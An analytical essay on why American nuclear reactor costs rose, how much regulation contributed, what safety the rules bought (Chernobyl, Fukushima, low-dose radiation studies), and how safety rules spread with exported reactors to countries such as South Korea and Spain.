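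Estimates of how much interest contributed to costs also differ because of inflation. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 65 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 per cent a decade earlier. Yet the Energy Information Administration attributes only a quarter of the real increase to interest and other time-related costs. Lenders charged high rates in the 1970s largely to make up for inflation, and in five of the years between 1971 and 1981 the real rate on reactor loans was negative. Real rates rose sharply after 1981, mainly affecting the owners of plants begun in the mid-1970s, who were still building.

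### Did building the same reactor again make it cheaper?

In most industries, costs fall as companies gain experience. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total output doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues found a rate of minus 115 per cent for 107 American reactors, meaning that costs more than doubled each time capacity doubled. They also looked separately at the four most common standard designs, in case combining designs had hidden some learning. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

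Costs also rose in France, even though one state-owned utility, EDF, bought reactors from one supplier and did its own engineering. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler calculated a French learning rate of minus 38 per cent, meaning that costs rose as France built more reactors. Benson reports that two other economists, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, later used more authoritative French accounts and argued that Grubler's costs for the later reactors were too high. Komanoff studied France's 58 reactors and found that real costs rose by 3 to 4 per cent a year, and that building identical units together saved a lot of money. American costs rose much faster, by about 18 per cent a year between the 1966–67 and 1974–75 plants.

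Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) attributed part of the difference to standardisation. They estimated cost and construction time together for French and American reactors, since each affects the other. Benson reads their results as implying a learning rate of about 10 per cent, but only when the same engineering firm built the same design again. American utilities rarely arranged this. They bought reactors from four suppliers and had about 20 engineering firms adapt the designs, so two plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it. This is probably why Eash-Gates and colleagues found no savings within standard designs. Changing rules also made it harder to repeat a design, but the NRC did not require utilities to use so many firms.

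Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for several countries and argued that the American experience was unusual. In their data, reactors under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979 had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke cites this comparison as evidence against changing rules during construction. The accident did not cause all of the gap, because costs were already rising quickly and a plant in trouble for other reasons was more likely to be still unfinished at the time of the accident.

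Critics of the study objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the cost of delayed plants, and that small early demonstration reactors distorted the trends. Lovering and colleagues replied that leaving out interest makes it possible to compare countries that borrow on different terms. That is a good reason to use overnight cost when comparing what it takes to build a reactor, but the buyer has to pay the interest too.

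### Why did utilities stop ordering reactors?

The collapse in reactor orders is a separate question from the rise in cost, though people often confuse the two. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) counts 231 American orders up to 1974, 15 more after that and none after 1977. Orders had therefore stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the rules that followed it cannot have caused the collapse.

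Between 1970 and 1989, utilities cancelled 134 reactors that they had ordered on the assumption that demand for electricity would keep growing quickly. Weaker demand explains these cancellations better than regulation does, but high costs contributed, so regulation still had some effect on orders. Delmas and Heiman add that lawsuits and sudden changes of policy made investors regard reactors as risky and require a higher return. Unpredictable regulation could therefore raise interest costs even for a plant that was finished on time.

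Evidence from other countries also points to demand. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) studied whether and when 79 countries connected their first sizeable reactor. Growth in electricity demand, the size of the economy and dependence on imported energy explained the pattern better than nuclear accidents or cheaper alternatives. Competitive electricity markets may well explain some recent decisions not to build reactors, on the theory that private investors will not take such large risks without guaranteed customers. But American orders dried up while most utilities were still monopolies with prices set by state regulators.

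American companies returned to nuclear power when the market improved. The NRC received 16 applications for 24 reactors within about a year from September 2007, after almost three decades with none. Davis, an economist at Berkeley, links the revival to record gas prices, new subsidies and the prospect of limits on carbon dioxide. Only two of the projects reached construction. The owners of one, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

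### Bad management and lost skills

The other project was Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which finished seven years late and more than $16 billion over its estimate, according to the Rhodium Group. The regulatory ratchet probably doesn't explain most of this. Rhodium says the second reactor took half as long to build as the first. Both had the same design and regulator, so inexperience must have caused much of the first reactor's delay. Almost nobody in the United States had built a reactor for a generation.

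Komanoff, who told an anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that nuclear power was finished, now supports it and blames Vogtle's cost on the plant's main owner, Georgia Power. In *Beyond Vogtle*, a September 2026 paper with James Boucher, he calls the company a serial incompetent and points out that it also bungled the site's first two reactors in the 1980s. The paper uses 1980s costs to predict that new American reactors will average $8,200 per kilowatt or less, half of what Vogtle cost. That prediction seems optimistic, because builders in the 1980s had crews and suppliers with years of reactor experience.

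The Energy Information Administration had earlier found that utilities which managed their own construction spent about 35 per cent less than those which hired an outside manager, and that only the first group's costs fell with experience. Some of the 35 per cent may reflect existing skill, since utilities that were already good at building power stations were probably more likely to manage their own projects. Still, both groups worked under the same federal rules.

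### South Korea and China

Strict rules alone do not seem to make reactors expensive. South Korea and China both drew heavily on the same American and international rules, yet South Korea is the standard example of a country that learned to build reactors more cheaply. For China, the MIT Climate Portal cites an article by Shangwei Liu and colleagues titled *China reins in the spiralling construction costs of nuclear power*.

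Eash-Gates and colleagues note that there is little independently checked cost data from China, Japan and South Korea, and state-owned companies can hide subsidies in cheap loans. Construction times are easier to verify. Benson finds that reactors in East Asia took 5.5 years to build on average, compared with 7.4 worldwide. East Asian builders also lost less time than others when they moved to larger, more complex plants.

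Benson's political explanation is that local governments have more reason than national ones to obstruct a plant, because people nearby bear most of the risk while the electricity goes to everyone. He compared reactors around the world, controlling for features such as size, temperature and type of cooling. Reactors took about 9.5 per cent longer to build in a country one standard deviation more decentralised than another, which is eight months for a typical large reactor. After political reform gave South Korea's local governments more power, for example, Yonggwang County delayed a project by cancelling its construction permits.

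Benson admits that his statistical result is fragile. It disappears when he compares only reactors of the same model, perhaps because few models exist in both centralised and decentralised countries. India also counts against the theory, since it is a federation but has greatly shortened construction times for its own heavy-water reactors. Within the United States, however, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that pro-environmental attitudes and policies were associated with higher costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, which fits the idea that local opposition matters.

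Benson also used the design features to predict how long each reactor should have taken to build. The predicted times did not rise much over the years, although actual construction times in the West did. The design changes recorded in his data therefore cannot explain the whole slowdown, but the data include little about safety systems, which the rules changed most.

The Asian record rules out the simplest version of the case against regulation, but the American rules may still have raised costs. Chinese wages were lower, and South Korea had a single state utility that could order the same plant repeatedly. A builder repeating a plant can satisfy a strict requirement once, in the design, and then reuse that design. An American builder in the 1970s often had to satisfy the same requirement halfway through a one-off project, with five other companies on the site, which might cost several times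 as much.

### What share can be defended?

Combining the American studies gives a rough estimate of what a well-run plant would have cost. In the figures that Forsyth and colleagues used, the median plant's overnight cost was 1.74 times that of a well-run one. If the same ratio held for plants begun in 1974 and 1975, which averaged $2,346 per kilowatt, a well-run plant of that group would have cost about $1,350 per kilowatt, compared with the 1966–67 average of $623.

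1. The total rise was $2,346 − $623 = $1,723.
2. The rise at a well-run plant was $1,350 − $623 = $727, or 42 per cent of the total.
3. The other 58 per cent was the gap between a well-run plant and an average one. If the regulator caused 22 per cent of that gap, this adds 13 per cent of the total.

If the rules caused all of the rise in cost at well-run plants, they account for about 55 per cent of the overall rise. That is close to the Energy Information Administration's figures, which imply that the rules caused one of the two doublings in cost. The agreement gives the estimates some support, but not strong confirmation, because both use the agency's costs and both attribute to the rules the effects of everything that changed over time.

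The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Utilities might have spent more on design and spare equipment even if the NRC had not ordered it, especially after seeing what Three Mile Island cost its owner. If the rules caused only half of the rise at well-run plants, their share falls to about a third. If Cohen is closer to the truth about regulatory turbulence, and the rules caused half of the gap between average and well-run plants, their share rises to about 70 per cent. This range is wide, but it excludes claims that regulation caused nearly all of the increase or hardly any of it.

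Much of the disagreement is over how to count the cost of a manager's bad response to a new rule. Suppose the NRC orders stronger pipe supports and a disorganised contractor takes three attempts to install them. Cohen would attribute most of the cost to the regulator, while Komanoff, in his recent work, would attribute much of it to the contractor. None of the extra work would have happened without the rule, but a better contractor would have needed to do only a third of it, so there is no way to divide the cost that everyone has to accept.

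## How much safety did the rules buy?

Nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, oil or gas, even on high estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. This record doesn't show whether stricter rules were worth their cost, because designers or operators may have contributed as much to reactor safety as regulators did. The best evidence for the rules comes from accidents at plants that lacked a basic protection. The evidence for later tightening is much weaker, especially for rules on very small doses of radiation.

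### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, combines published estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution. A large reactor generates about one terawatt-hour (TWh) in seven weeks.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear death rate includes about 2,300 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred from Chernobyl. Reactors had generated roughly 97,000 TWh by 2021, so counting 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the rate to about 0.2 deaths per TWh, and counting 60,000 would raise it to about 0.6, which is still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

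But a single accident can change averages like these. Most of the hydropower deaths come from one disaster, the collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975, which may have killed 171,000 people. The same table compiled in 1974 would have ranked hydropower among the safest sources.

### Predicted meltdowns and near misses

Most countries have had too few meltdowns to measure how often they happen, so engineers calculate an expected rate. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and multiply the chance of each by the chance that the back-up systems then fail. They add up the results to get the core damage frequency. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen for the NRC put it at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year for American plants. Westinghouse's estimate for the AP1000, the design at Vogtle, is about 1 in 2 million.

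By this calculation, the newer design is a hundred times safer. Regulation explains only part of the improvement, since American utilities had asked designers for a core-damage risk of 1 in 100,000 a year when the NRC's goal was 1 in 10,000. The calculation also leaves out any failure that nobody thought of. An analyst in 1974 would probably not have listed a technician's candle, which started the Browns Ferry fire the next year.

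The NRC studies precursors, which are real events that brought a plant closer to core damage. It calls a precursor significant if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in 1,000. The latest significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where acid from the cooling water had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The rules were strict enough, and NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, but the agency hesitated and let it run for another six weeks.

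### Did closer scrutiny make plants safer?

Benson's *Uranium Triangle* study is the most direct attempt to find out. The title refers to the alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee that ran American nuclear policy until the 1970s. To measure the burden of regulation, Benson counted new and revised regulatory guides, amendments to each plant's safety reports, documents that state governments filed in licensing cases, and the months that each application spent under review. Several of these measures turn sharply upwards around 1970. The review times are easiest to compare if one groups reactors by the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971:

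| Average months under review | Approved before the ruling | Under review at the time | Applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 14 | 40 | 33 |
| Operating licence | 21 | 46 | 82 |

Operating-licence reviews kept getting longer while construction-permit reviews did not, so the new environmental paperwork cannot be the whole explanation. States also became more active. Where a state's participation was one standard deviation higher, the operating licence took about 9 per cent longer. After 1971, mainly the more liberal states took part.

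Benson measured safety by the reports that operators must file when something goes wrong, such as an unplanned shutdown or a failed safety system. The reporting criteria were the same for all plants from 1984, so the study covers 115 reactors from then until 2020. Among reactors of similar age, those whose operating licences had spent longer under review reported fewer incidents. A review 1 per cent longer went with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. If that relationship held across the whole increase in review times, from 21 months to 82, the longer reviews would go with 42 per cent fewer reports.

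That would be an impressive return on the extra scrutiny, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Benson doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect, and few of the reported incidents were serious. The other measures of scrutiny had no detectable relationship with safety, including the time spent on construction permits, the number of amendments and the involvement of state governments. (Amendments may be a poor test, because reviewers demanded more of them from weaker designs.)

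Newer reactors did not file fewer reports than older ones. If longer reviews had cut incidents by 42 per cent, the plants that went through the long reviews of the late 1970s should have filed fewer reports than those the commission had approved more quickly a decade earlier. This may be because the commission applied its most important new requirements, such as the core cooling rule, to old plants as well. As Benson acknowledges, improvements that reached every plant would not show up in a comparison between them.

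The biggest improvement came after the plants had opened. Operators filed about five reports a month for a typical reactor in the mid-1980s, and have filed about one every three months since 2001. For the same reactor, they filed 97 per cent fewer in 2020 than in 1984. Better operation must explain most of that, though the training rules and inspectors that followed Three Mile Island may have contributed. Benson also found about a sixth fewer reports at reactors that traditional utilities had transferred to companies selling power in competitive markets, which lose money whenever a reactor stops.

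### Chernobyl and the missing containment

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had let the reactor fall to low power and had disabled some of its protections. In this design, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, and the control rods had graphite tips that briefly sped it up further as they went in. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded. Its graphite burned for days, with no containment to separate the fire from the open air.

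A containment building would probably have reduced the release from Chernobyl, but few were built to withstand an explosion like that one. The reactor also lacked a more important protection, a core that naturally counteracts a sudden rise in power. American design criteria had required this since 1971, but in the conditions of the test, Chernobyl's core amplified the rise. A Soviet commission later concluded that the design had broken the Soviet Union's own safety rules. The accident is strong evidence for requiring both protections, and for having a regulator that can refuse a powerful ministry.

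About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. Estimates of later deaths depend mostly on how large a population they cover. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the affected countries, looked at the most exposed people, and the World Health Organization added residents of less contaminated areas. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues covered all of Europe. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for Green members of the European Parliament, covered the world.

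| Estimate | People counted | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | about 600,000 most exposed | up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | several million more residents | about 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | Europe, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700–38,000) |
| Fairlie and Sumner, 2006 | the world | 30,000–60,000 |

The four estimates conflict less than they seem to. All are based on the assumption that risk is roughly proportional to dose, and the larger ones come from adding up very small risks across a very large population.

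### Fukushima and the sea wall

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid, and its diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of under 6 metres. The water flooded and disabled most of the generators, several of which were in basements. Three cores melted over the next few days. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and kept two other reactors safe.

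The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. It survived because Tohoku Electric had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea. Tohoku Electric and TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, answered to the same national regulator, so Onagawa's safety came from its owner's caution. The regulator failed by letting TEPCO be less cautious, even though TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres.

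The case for strict rules is weaker on back-up power. Under Japanese guidance, designers did not need to plan for a long loss of all power. Since 1988 the United States had required plants to prepare for a blackout, but usually one of only four to eight hours. Fukushima was without power for days, so an American plant that complied fully with the rule could have melted down too.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness after the Fukushima accident. The Japanese government has accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related. The UN's scientific committee on radiation expects no detectable rise in cancer among the public, while John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected about 130 cancer deaths, with a range from 15 to 1,100. Officials attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly of old people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. The American Nuclear Society's *A better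 model?* blames such deaths partly on exaggerated fear of low doses. Some evacuation was surely right while nobody knew how much radioactive material would escape, but moving frail patients in a hurry probably killed more people than the radiation would have.

### Why small doses are so hard to study

The argument over the linear no-threshold model (LNT) has lasted for decades because the effect it predicts is smaller than ordinary variation in cancer. Suppose that a million people each receive an extra 1 rem. About 200,000 of them will die of cancer anyway, and LNT predicts another 500 deaths. Chance alone will typically move the total by about 400 in either direction:

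√(1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 400

The comparison group will vary by just as much. At half the dose, a study needs four times as many people to see the effect as clearly. Even a huge study can go wrong, because 500 deaths is only 0.25 per cent of the total, and a slight difference in smoking between the two groups could hide an effect that size or create a false one.

Cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received in a second. Many radiation specialists therefore assume that slow exposure carries less risk per unit of dose than the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki faced. The survivor data are also of limited help in estimating risk at the lowest doses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) reports that a recent analysis of the survivors found no statistically significant increase in cancer in women below about 125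 milligrays, or in men below 300.

(A gray measures absorbed energy. For the radiation that most nuclear workers receive, one gray is about one sievert, or 100 rem.)

### The nuclear workers

Nuclear workers are a better group to study because they wore radiation badges and received their doses slowly. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (2023), Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues reported on INWORKS, a study of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. They matched badge records to death certificates and compared workers of the same country, sex, age and social class who had received different doses.

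The death rate from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues) rose by 52 per cent per gray of radiation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. A worker who accumulated 100 milligrays, twice the American annual limit, would therefore have a rate about 5 per cent higher. The average worker received about 18 milligrays over a career, which implies a rise of about 1 per cent, or a few hundred of the 28,089 solid cancer deaths in the study.

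If a threshold protected people at low doses, the effect should fade when researchers leave out workers with high doses. It became steeper instead:

| Workers' total dose, milligrays | Rise in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 | 130% | −133% to 406% |

This is the best recent evidence for LNT, or at least against a threshold as high as 50 milligrays. Below 20 milligrays, the interval is wide enough to include both no harm to the workers and a great deal of it.

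The study had no individual records of smoking, but smoking is unlikely to explain the whole result. Leaving out lung cancer reduced the estimate only to 46 per cent. There was also little sign that higher doses went with more chronic lung disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation probably do not.

A more troubling problem is that the effect was 122 per cent per gray among workers hired from 1958 onwards but only 20 per cent among those hired earlier. Richard Wakeford, an epidemiologist at Manchester, had called worker studies an important chance to check the assumptions of radiation protection in *Overview of epidemiological studies of nuclear workers* (2021), but in 2025 he complained that such differences made INWORKS "disappointingly difficult" to interpret. In reply, Richardson, Laurier and colleagues argued in *Worker studies and their interpretation* (2025) that inaccurate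 early badges did not explain the difference, because the estimate for leukaemia hardly varied with date of hire. They suspect that radiation and smoking interact so that radiation's relative effect is smaller in generations that smoked more. This is plausible, but they are still testing it.

Boice, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality from leukemia, cancer and heart disease*, followed 135,193 American reactor workers for an average of 30 years. They found a 1 per cent rise in solid cancer deaths per 100 milligrays, with an interval from −3 to 5 per cent, and concluded that there was little evidence of an effect. But the top of that interval is close to the INWORKS estimate of 5.2 per cent, so the two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both also found signs of a larger effect on leukaemia.

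The wider literature also tends to support the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, graded 29 studies by how well they supported it. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports that 17 per cent gave strong support, 21 per cent moderate and 31 per cent weak to moderate, while 14 per cent were inconclusive and 17 per cent gave no support.

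Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) proposes keeping the limit for workers at 5 rem a year but dropping every requirement to reduce doses further. It notes that studies of people in places with high natural radiation have found no conclusive evidence of extra cancer. This is weak evidence against LNT, though, because such studies would often miss an effect of the size LNT predicts.

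Even the NRC, which is now trying to drop ALARA, has not adopted a threshold. In its 2026 proposal, it found no accepted replacement for the linear model and cited a 2020 review that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A threshold near 1 rem would still matter a great deal, because almost all public exposure from normally operating reactors is far below it, while many workers exceed it over a career.

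ALARA in practice can be criticized even if LNT is true. NRC guidance values avoiding one person-rem at about $5,200. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million for each death avoided, close to what American agencies generally consider worth spending to save a life. The NRC reports that companies' own benchmarks are often well above its figure. Companies with those higher benchmarks spend too much on safety if LNT is right, and if radiation is harmless below some dose, part of that spending prevents no deaths.

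### When fossil fuel replaces a reactor

A rule can also cause deaths if it closes a reactor, or prevents one from opening, and a coal plant makes the electricity instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity. That is probably too simple, but the number would still be very large if other sources had supplied half the electricity.

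Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha measured the effects of replacing nuclear power in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima.

1. They used hourly data to train a machine-learning model to predict how much each of the other power stations would generate in given conditions.
2. They ran the model as if the closed reactors were still operating, and compared the results with what had happened.
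3. They converted the extra fuel burned into air pollution, and the pollution into deaths.

Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. The 2019 version of the paper estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The published version put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths, and found that the reduced risk of accidents could not plausibly offset that cost. The death estimate relies on a statistical link between small amounts of pollution and mortality, much as LNT links small doses of radiation to deaths. It would be inconsistent to accept one estimate and dismiss the other without looking at the evidence for each.

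The Tennessee Valley's nuclear closures in the 1980s are closer to ordinary safety regulation than Germany's, which were a political decision about the whole industry. Two large plants there shut down in 1985 amid the NRC's tougher inspections, and the region's coal stations made up most of the lost power. Edson Severnini found that babies born afterwards in the most polluted counties weighed about 5 per cent less.

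The same reasoning applies to plants that utilities never finished. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year. At the rates in the first table, replacing that output for 40 years would cause about 7,800 deaths with coal or 900 with gas. The coal figure is nearly twice the Chernobyl Forum's estimate. It applies only where coal took the reactor's place, and many of the cancelled American reactors no longer had customers for their power anyway. But if the rules stopped even a few reactors that coal then replaced, the extra deaths could outweigh a large safety benefit from the rules.

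### What 20,000 reactor-years can rule out

All these comparisons use average risk, and critics of nuclear power are often more worried about a rare accident much worse than any so far. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, with three accidents that melted the core of a large plant, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one:

3 ÷ 20,000 = 1 accident per 6,700 reactor-years

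If the true average had been 1 in 100,000, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.2 and the chance of three or more about 0.1 per cent, which is low enough to rule out that rate for past reactors. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number would have been 2 and the chance of three or more about 32 per cent, so that rate is quite possible.

The record of one country is much less informative. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At the world's average rate, one would expect 0.7 meltdowns in that time, and the chance of having none would be about 50 per cent. Nobody can tell from the clean record alone whether the rules of the 1980s made American plants safer than the rest of the world's.

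Operating experience cannot practically confirm the very low accident rates expected of new designs. Operators would need about 6 million reactor-years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen no more often than once in 2 million reactor-years. The world's 440 or so reactors would take more than 13,000 years to accumulate that much experience. Regulators therefore have to judge new designs by engineering analysis, which is one reason they keep asking for more of it.

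If a hypothetical accident that kills 100,000 people happened on average once in 100,000 reactor-years, there is an 82 per cent chance that the world would not have seen one yet. The risk would add only one expected death per reactor-year, or about 0.13 per TWh, which would leave nuclear power far safer than gas on average. It should hardly change the view of someone who cares only about expected deaths. But most people think 100,000 deaths in one region, with a city evacuated for decades, are worse than the same number spread thinly over a century. A government that shares their view has a reason, beyond the average death rate, to pay for strong containment and flood protection. The same view gives much less support to spending heavily on reducing a worker's dose from 1 rem to half a rem.

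## How do safety rules travel with exported reactors?

Countries that bought American reactors usually adopted American safety rules too, because the seller had written the plant's safety documents to satisfy those rules. Eastern European countries that bought Soviet reactors similarly adopted Soviet practice, including its gaps. Exports therefore help explain why different countries have similar rules, but not why those rules are strict.

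### Four ways for a rule to spread

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, distinguish four ways in which one government's choice can influence another's. Applied to reactors, their theories predict different things:

| Mechanism | How it works | Prediction for reactor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful country makes refusal costly | Sellers or lenders insist on their rules, and buyers drop them when they can |
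| Competition | Governments match their rivals to win investment or exports | Countries loosen rules when their rivals do |
| Learning | Governments adopt what seems to have worked elsewhere | Buyers copy countries with good safety records, whoever sold them the reactor |
| Emulation | Governments copy countries they admire or resemble, without being able to judge the results | Buyers copy whole texts, even parts they cannot enforce |

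If each country had simply decided alone, its supplier should make no difference to its rules once one allows for the type of reactor.

The categories overlap. Simmons and colleagues count a monopoly of expertise as a possible form of coercion, and they admit that learning from the few available examples is hard to distinguish from emulation. A country with one reactor, one supplier and a handful of trained engineers could fit any of these descriptions.

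### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share its civil nuclear technology, an offer that became the Atoms for Peace programme. By 1962 the US government had helped pay for 26 research reactors abroad and given equipment grants to 19 other countries, according to the NRC's history of its international assistance. Hundreds of foreign students had taken courses at American laboratories. The government also subsidised enriched uranium, which American power reactors needed and some rival designs did not. American reactors later outsold foreign ones by two to one.

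Countries that received this help had to accept inspections to show that they were not diverting nuclear material to bombs, but they did not have to adopt American safety rules. Officials worried about accidents abroad, and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that American prestige would suffer if badly trained operators blew up a reactor in Spain. The commission's main remedy was training. By the early 1970s foreign regulators could work temporarily in its regulatory offices, with their governments or the IAEA paying, and countries that had ordered American reactors had priority for help.

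The United States chose not to use export licences, a much stronger means of spreading its safety rules. Congress pressed the NRC to certify exported reactors the way the aviation authority certifies aircraft. Environmental groups wanted it to study the local effects of a Westinghouse reactor planned for the Philippines, 12 miles from an American naval base. The commissioners decided that safety in the Philippines was for the Philippine government to judge, and that they would consider only effects on American territory and on the global commons, such as the oceans. For two reactors bound for South Korea, NRC staff likewise studied the radiological risk to the global commons.

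A government determined to force its safety rules on buyers would surely have used those licences to do so. Softer coercion is more plausible, because buyers had few other sources of expertise. The IAEA began work on common reactor guidelines only in about 1974, and negotiating them took some 20 years. Until then, developing countries relied on the exporter's national standards.

Countries often chose their reactor supplier because of alliances. Brutschin and colleagues found that closeness to a major supplier helped explain which countries adopted nuclear power and when. Exports are therefore a fairly good test of whether safety rules spread with reactors, since Bulgaria and Spain probably did not choose their suppliers by comparing safety rules.

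### Why buyers wanted a reference plant

A buyer without an experienced regulator could protect itself by asking for a reactor that the seller's regulator had already approved. The industry calls the approved plant a reference plant, and the exported reactor follows its design. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Making Use of the Reference Plant Concept for Licensing New Nuclear Units* (2019), some countries require a reference plant by law, while in others the regulator recommends one or the buyer asks for one.

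The arrangement brings the seller's rules with it, roughly as follows:

1. The seller provides a safety analysis report, which explains how each system of the reference plant meets the rules in the seller's country.
2. The buyer's regulator obtains the evaluation that the seller's regulator made of that report. This usually takes a formal agreement, because the documents belong to other people.
3. The buyer's regulator concentrates on the differences, such as earthquakes at the new site or a changed layout.
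4. It still needs rules by which to judge the design. If it writes its own, the seller must redo much of the report. If it adopts the seller's rules, it can use the report almost as it stands.

The IAEA's *Licensing the First Nuclear Power Plant* (2012) lists adopting or adapting the regulations of the seller's country as an option for newcomers. But it advises countries that want to keep their choice of technology open to start with neutral rules, such as rules that follow IAEA standards. Otherwise a country could commit to one supplier's design before seeing the other bids.

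Reference plants can also pass rules on at second or third hand. Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania was the reference for Fessenheim in France, which was a reference for Bugey, which was the reference for Tricastin, which was the reference for Koeberg in South Africa. (The original need not even be finished. Taishan in China started up years before Flamanville 3, the French plant on which its builders modelled it.)

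IRDP's *General Safety Requirements for Licensing of Nuclear Power Reactors* is a model rulebook meant for national regulators to make binding. It copies many passages word for word from American federal regulations and IAEA requirements.

### South Korea

Westinghouse supplied South Korea's first commercial reactor, Kori 1, which went on line in 1978, before the country had a complete system of regulation. In 1982 a consultant, S. Levy, reviewed the programme for the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. According to von Hippel's (2010) *Summary of "Update Review of Safety Aspects of Nuclear Power Program"*, Levy thought Korea urgently needed a strong, independent regulator and its own safety laws, codes and standards. Levy also wanted the rules introduced no faster than the regulator and the industry could absorb them.

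The review also brought newer American requirements to Korea. Kori 1 had the weaknesses of 1970s American practice, and the review called for a plan of upgrades to correct them, based on the lessons of Three Mile Island, only three years after the accident. It also said Korean operators had to realise that reactors need continual upgrading.

One of Korea's first three reactors, at Wolsong, was Canadian, so its licensing helps separate the influence of the hardware from that of the United States. Korean officials applied Canadian policy documents and engineering codes in their reviews, but they also consulted American regulations, regulatory guides and review plans. Their use of Canadian documents shows that the hardware mattered, but American rules had become a general reference for Korean regulators, even for a reactor that no American company had designed. Canada's approach may also have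 been harder to copy. Whelan's *'Exporting' the Canadian Licensing Process* discusses specific problems that Canadian licensing practices caused for regulators overseas.

Korea then set out to build reactors itself. For Hanbit 3 and 4, Korean companies became the main contractors and acquired the technology from their foreign partners. The reference plant was Palo Verde in Arizona, designed by the American company Combustion Engineering. KEDO, an international organisation, tried to build two reactors of South Korea's later standard design in North Korea. It described the design as a smaller, updated version of Combustion Engineering's System 80, whose standard safety report the NRC had approved. KEDO had South Korea's safety institute review the project by South Korean practice. If the project had not collapsed, American requirements might have reached North Korea through South Korea.

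Korea's larger APR1400, the model for the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, also has American origins, as World Nuclear News explains in *Korean reactor design certified for use in USA*. The NRC approved the design for use in the United States in 2019, in its *Advanced Power Reactor 1400 (APR1400) Design Certification*. The approval suggests that Korean designers had stayed close to American rules for decades, although companies can adapt a design before they apply.

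### Spain and Taiwan

Six of Spain's seven working reactors are American designs, and the seventh, Trillo, is German. Spanish operating licences require each owner to report every year on new safety rules in the country where its reactor's design originated, and to analyse whether they apply to its plant. This is strong evidence that safety rules spread with exported reactors, because the Spanish government names the foreign source in the licence.

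Spanish inspectors enforce the borrowed standards too. In 2022 Spain's Nuclear Safety Council (CSN) warned the Almaraz plant for placing cables closer together than an American engineering standard allows. Cable separation was a lesson of the Browns Ferry fire. In 2024 the CSN proposed a penalty connected with Almaraz's move to another American standard, on fire protection. The CSN also bases its supervision of plants on the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, which colour-codes problems by their importance for safety.

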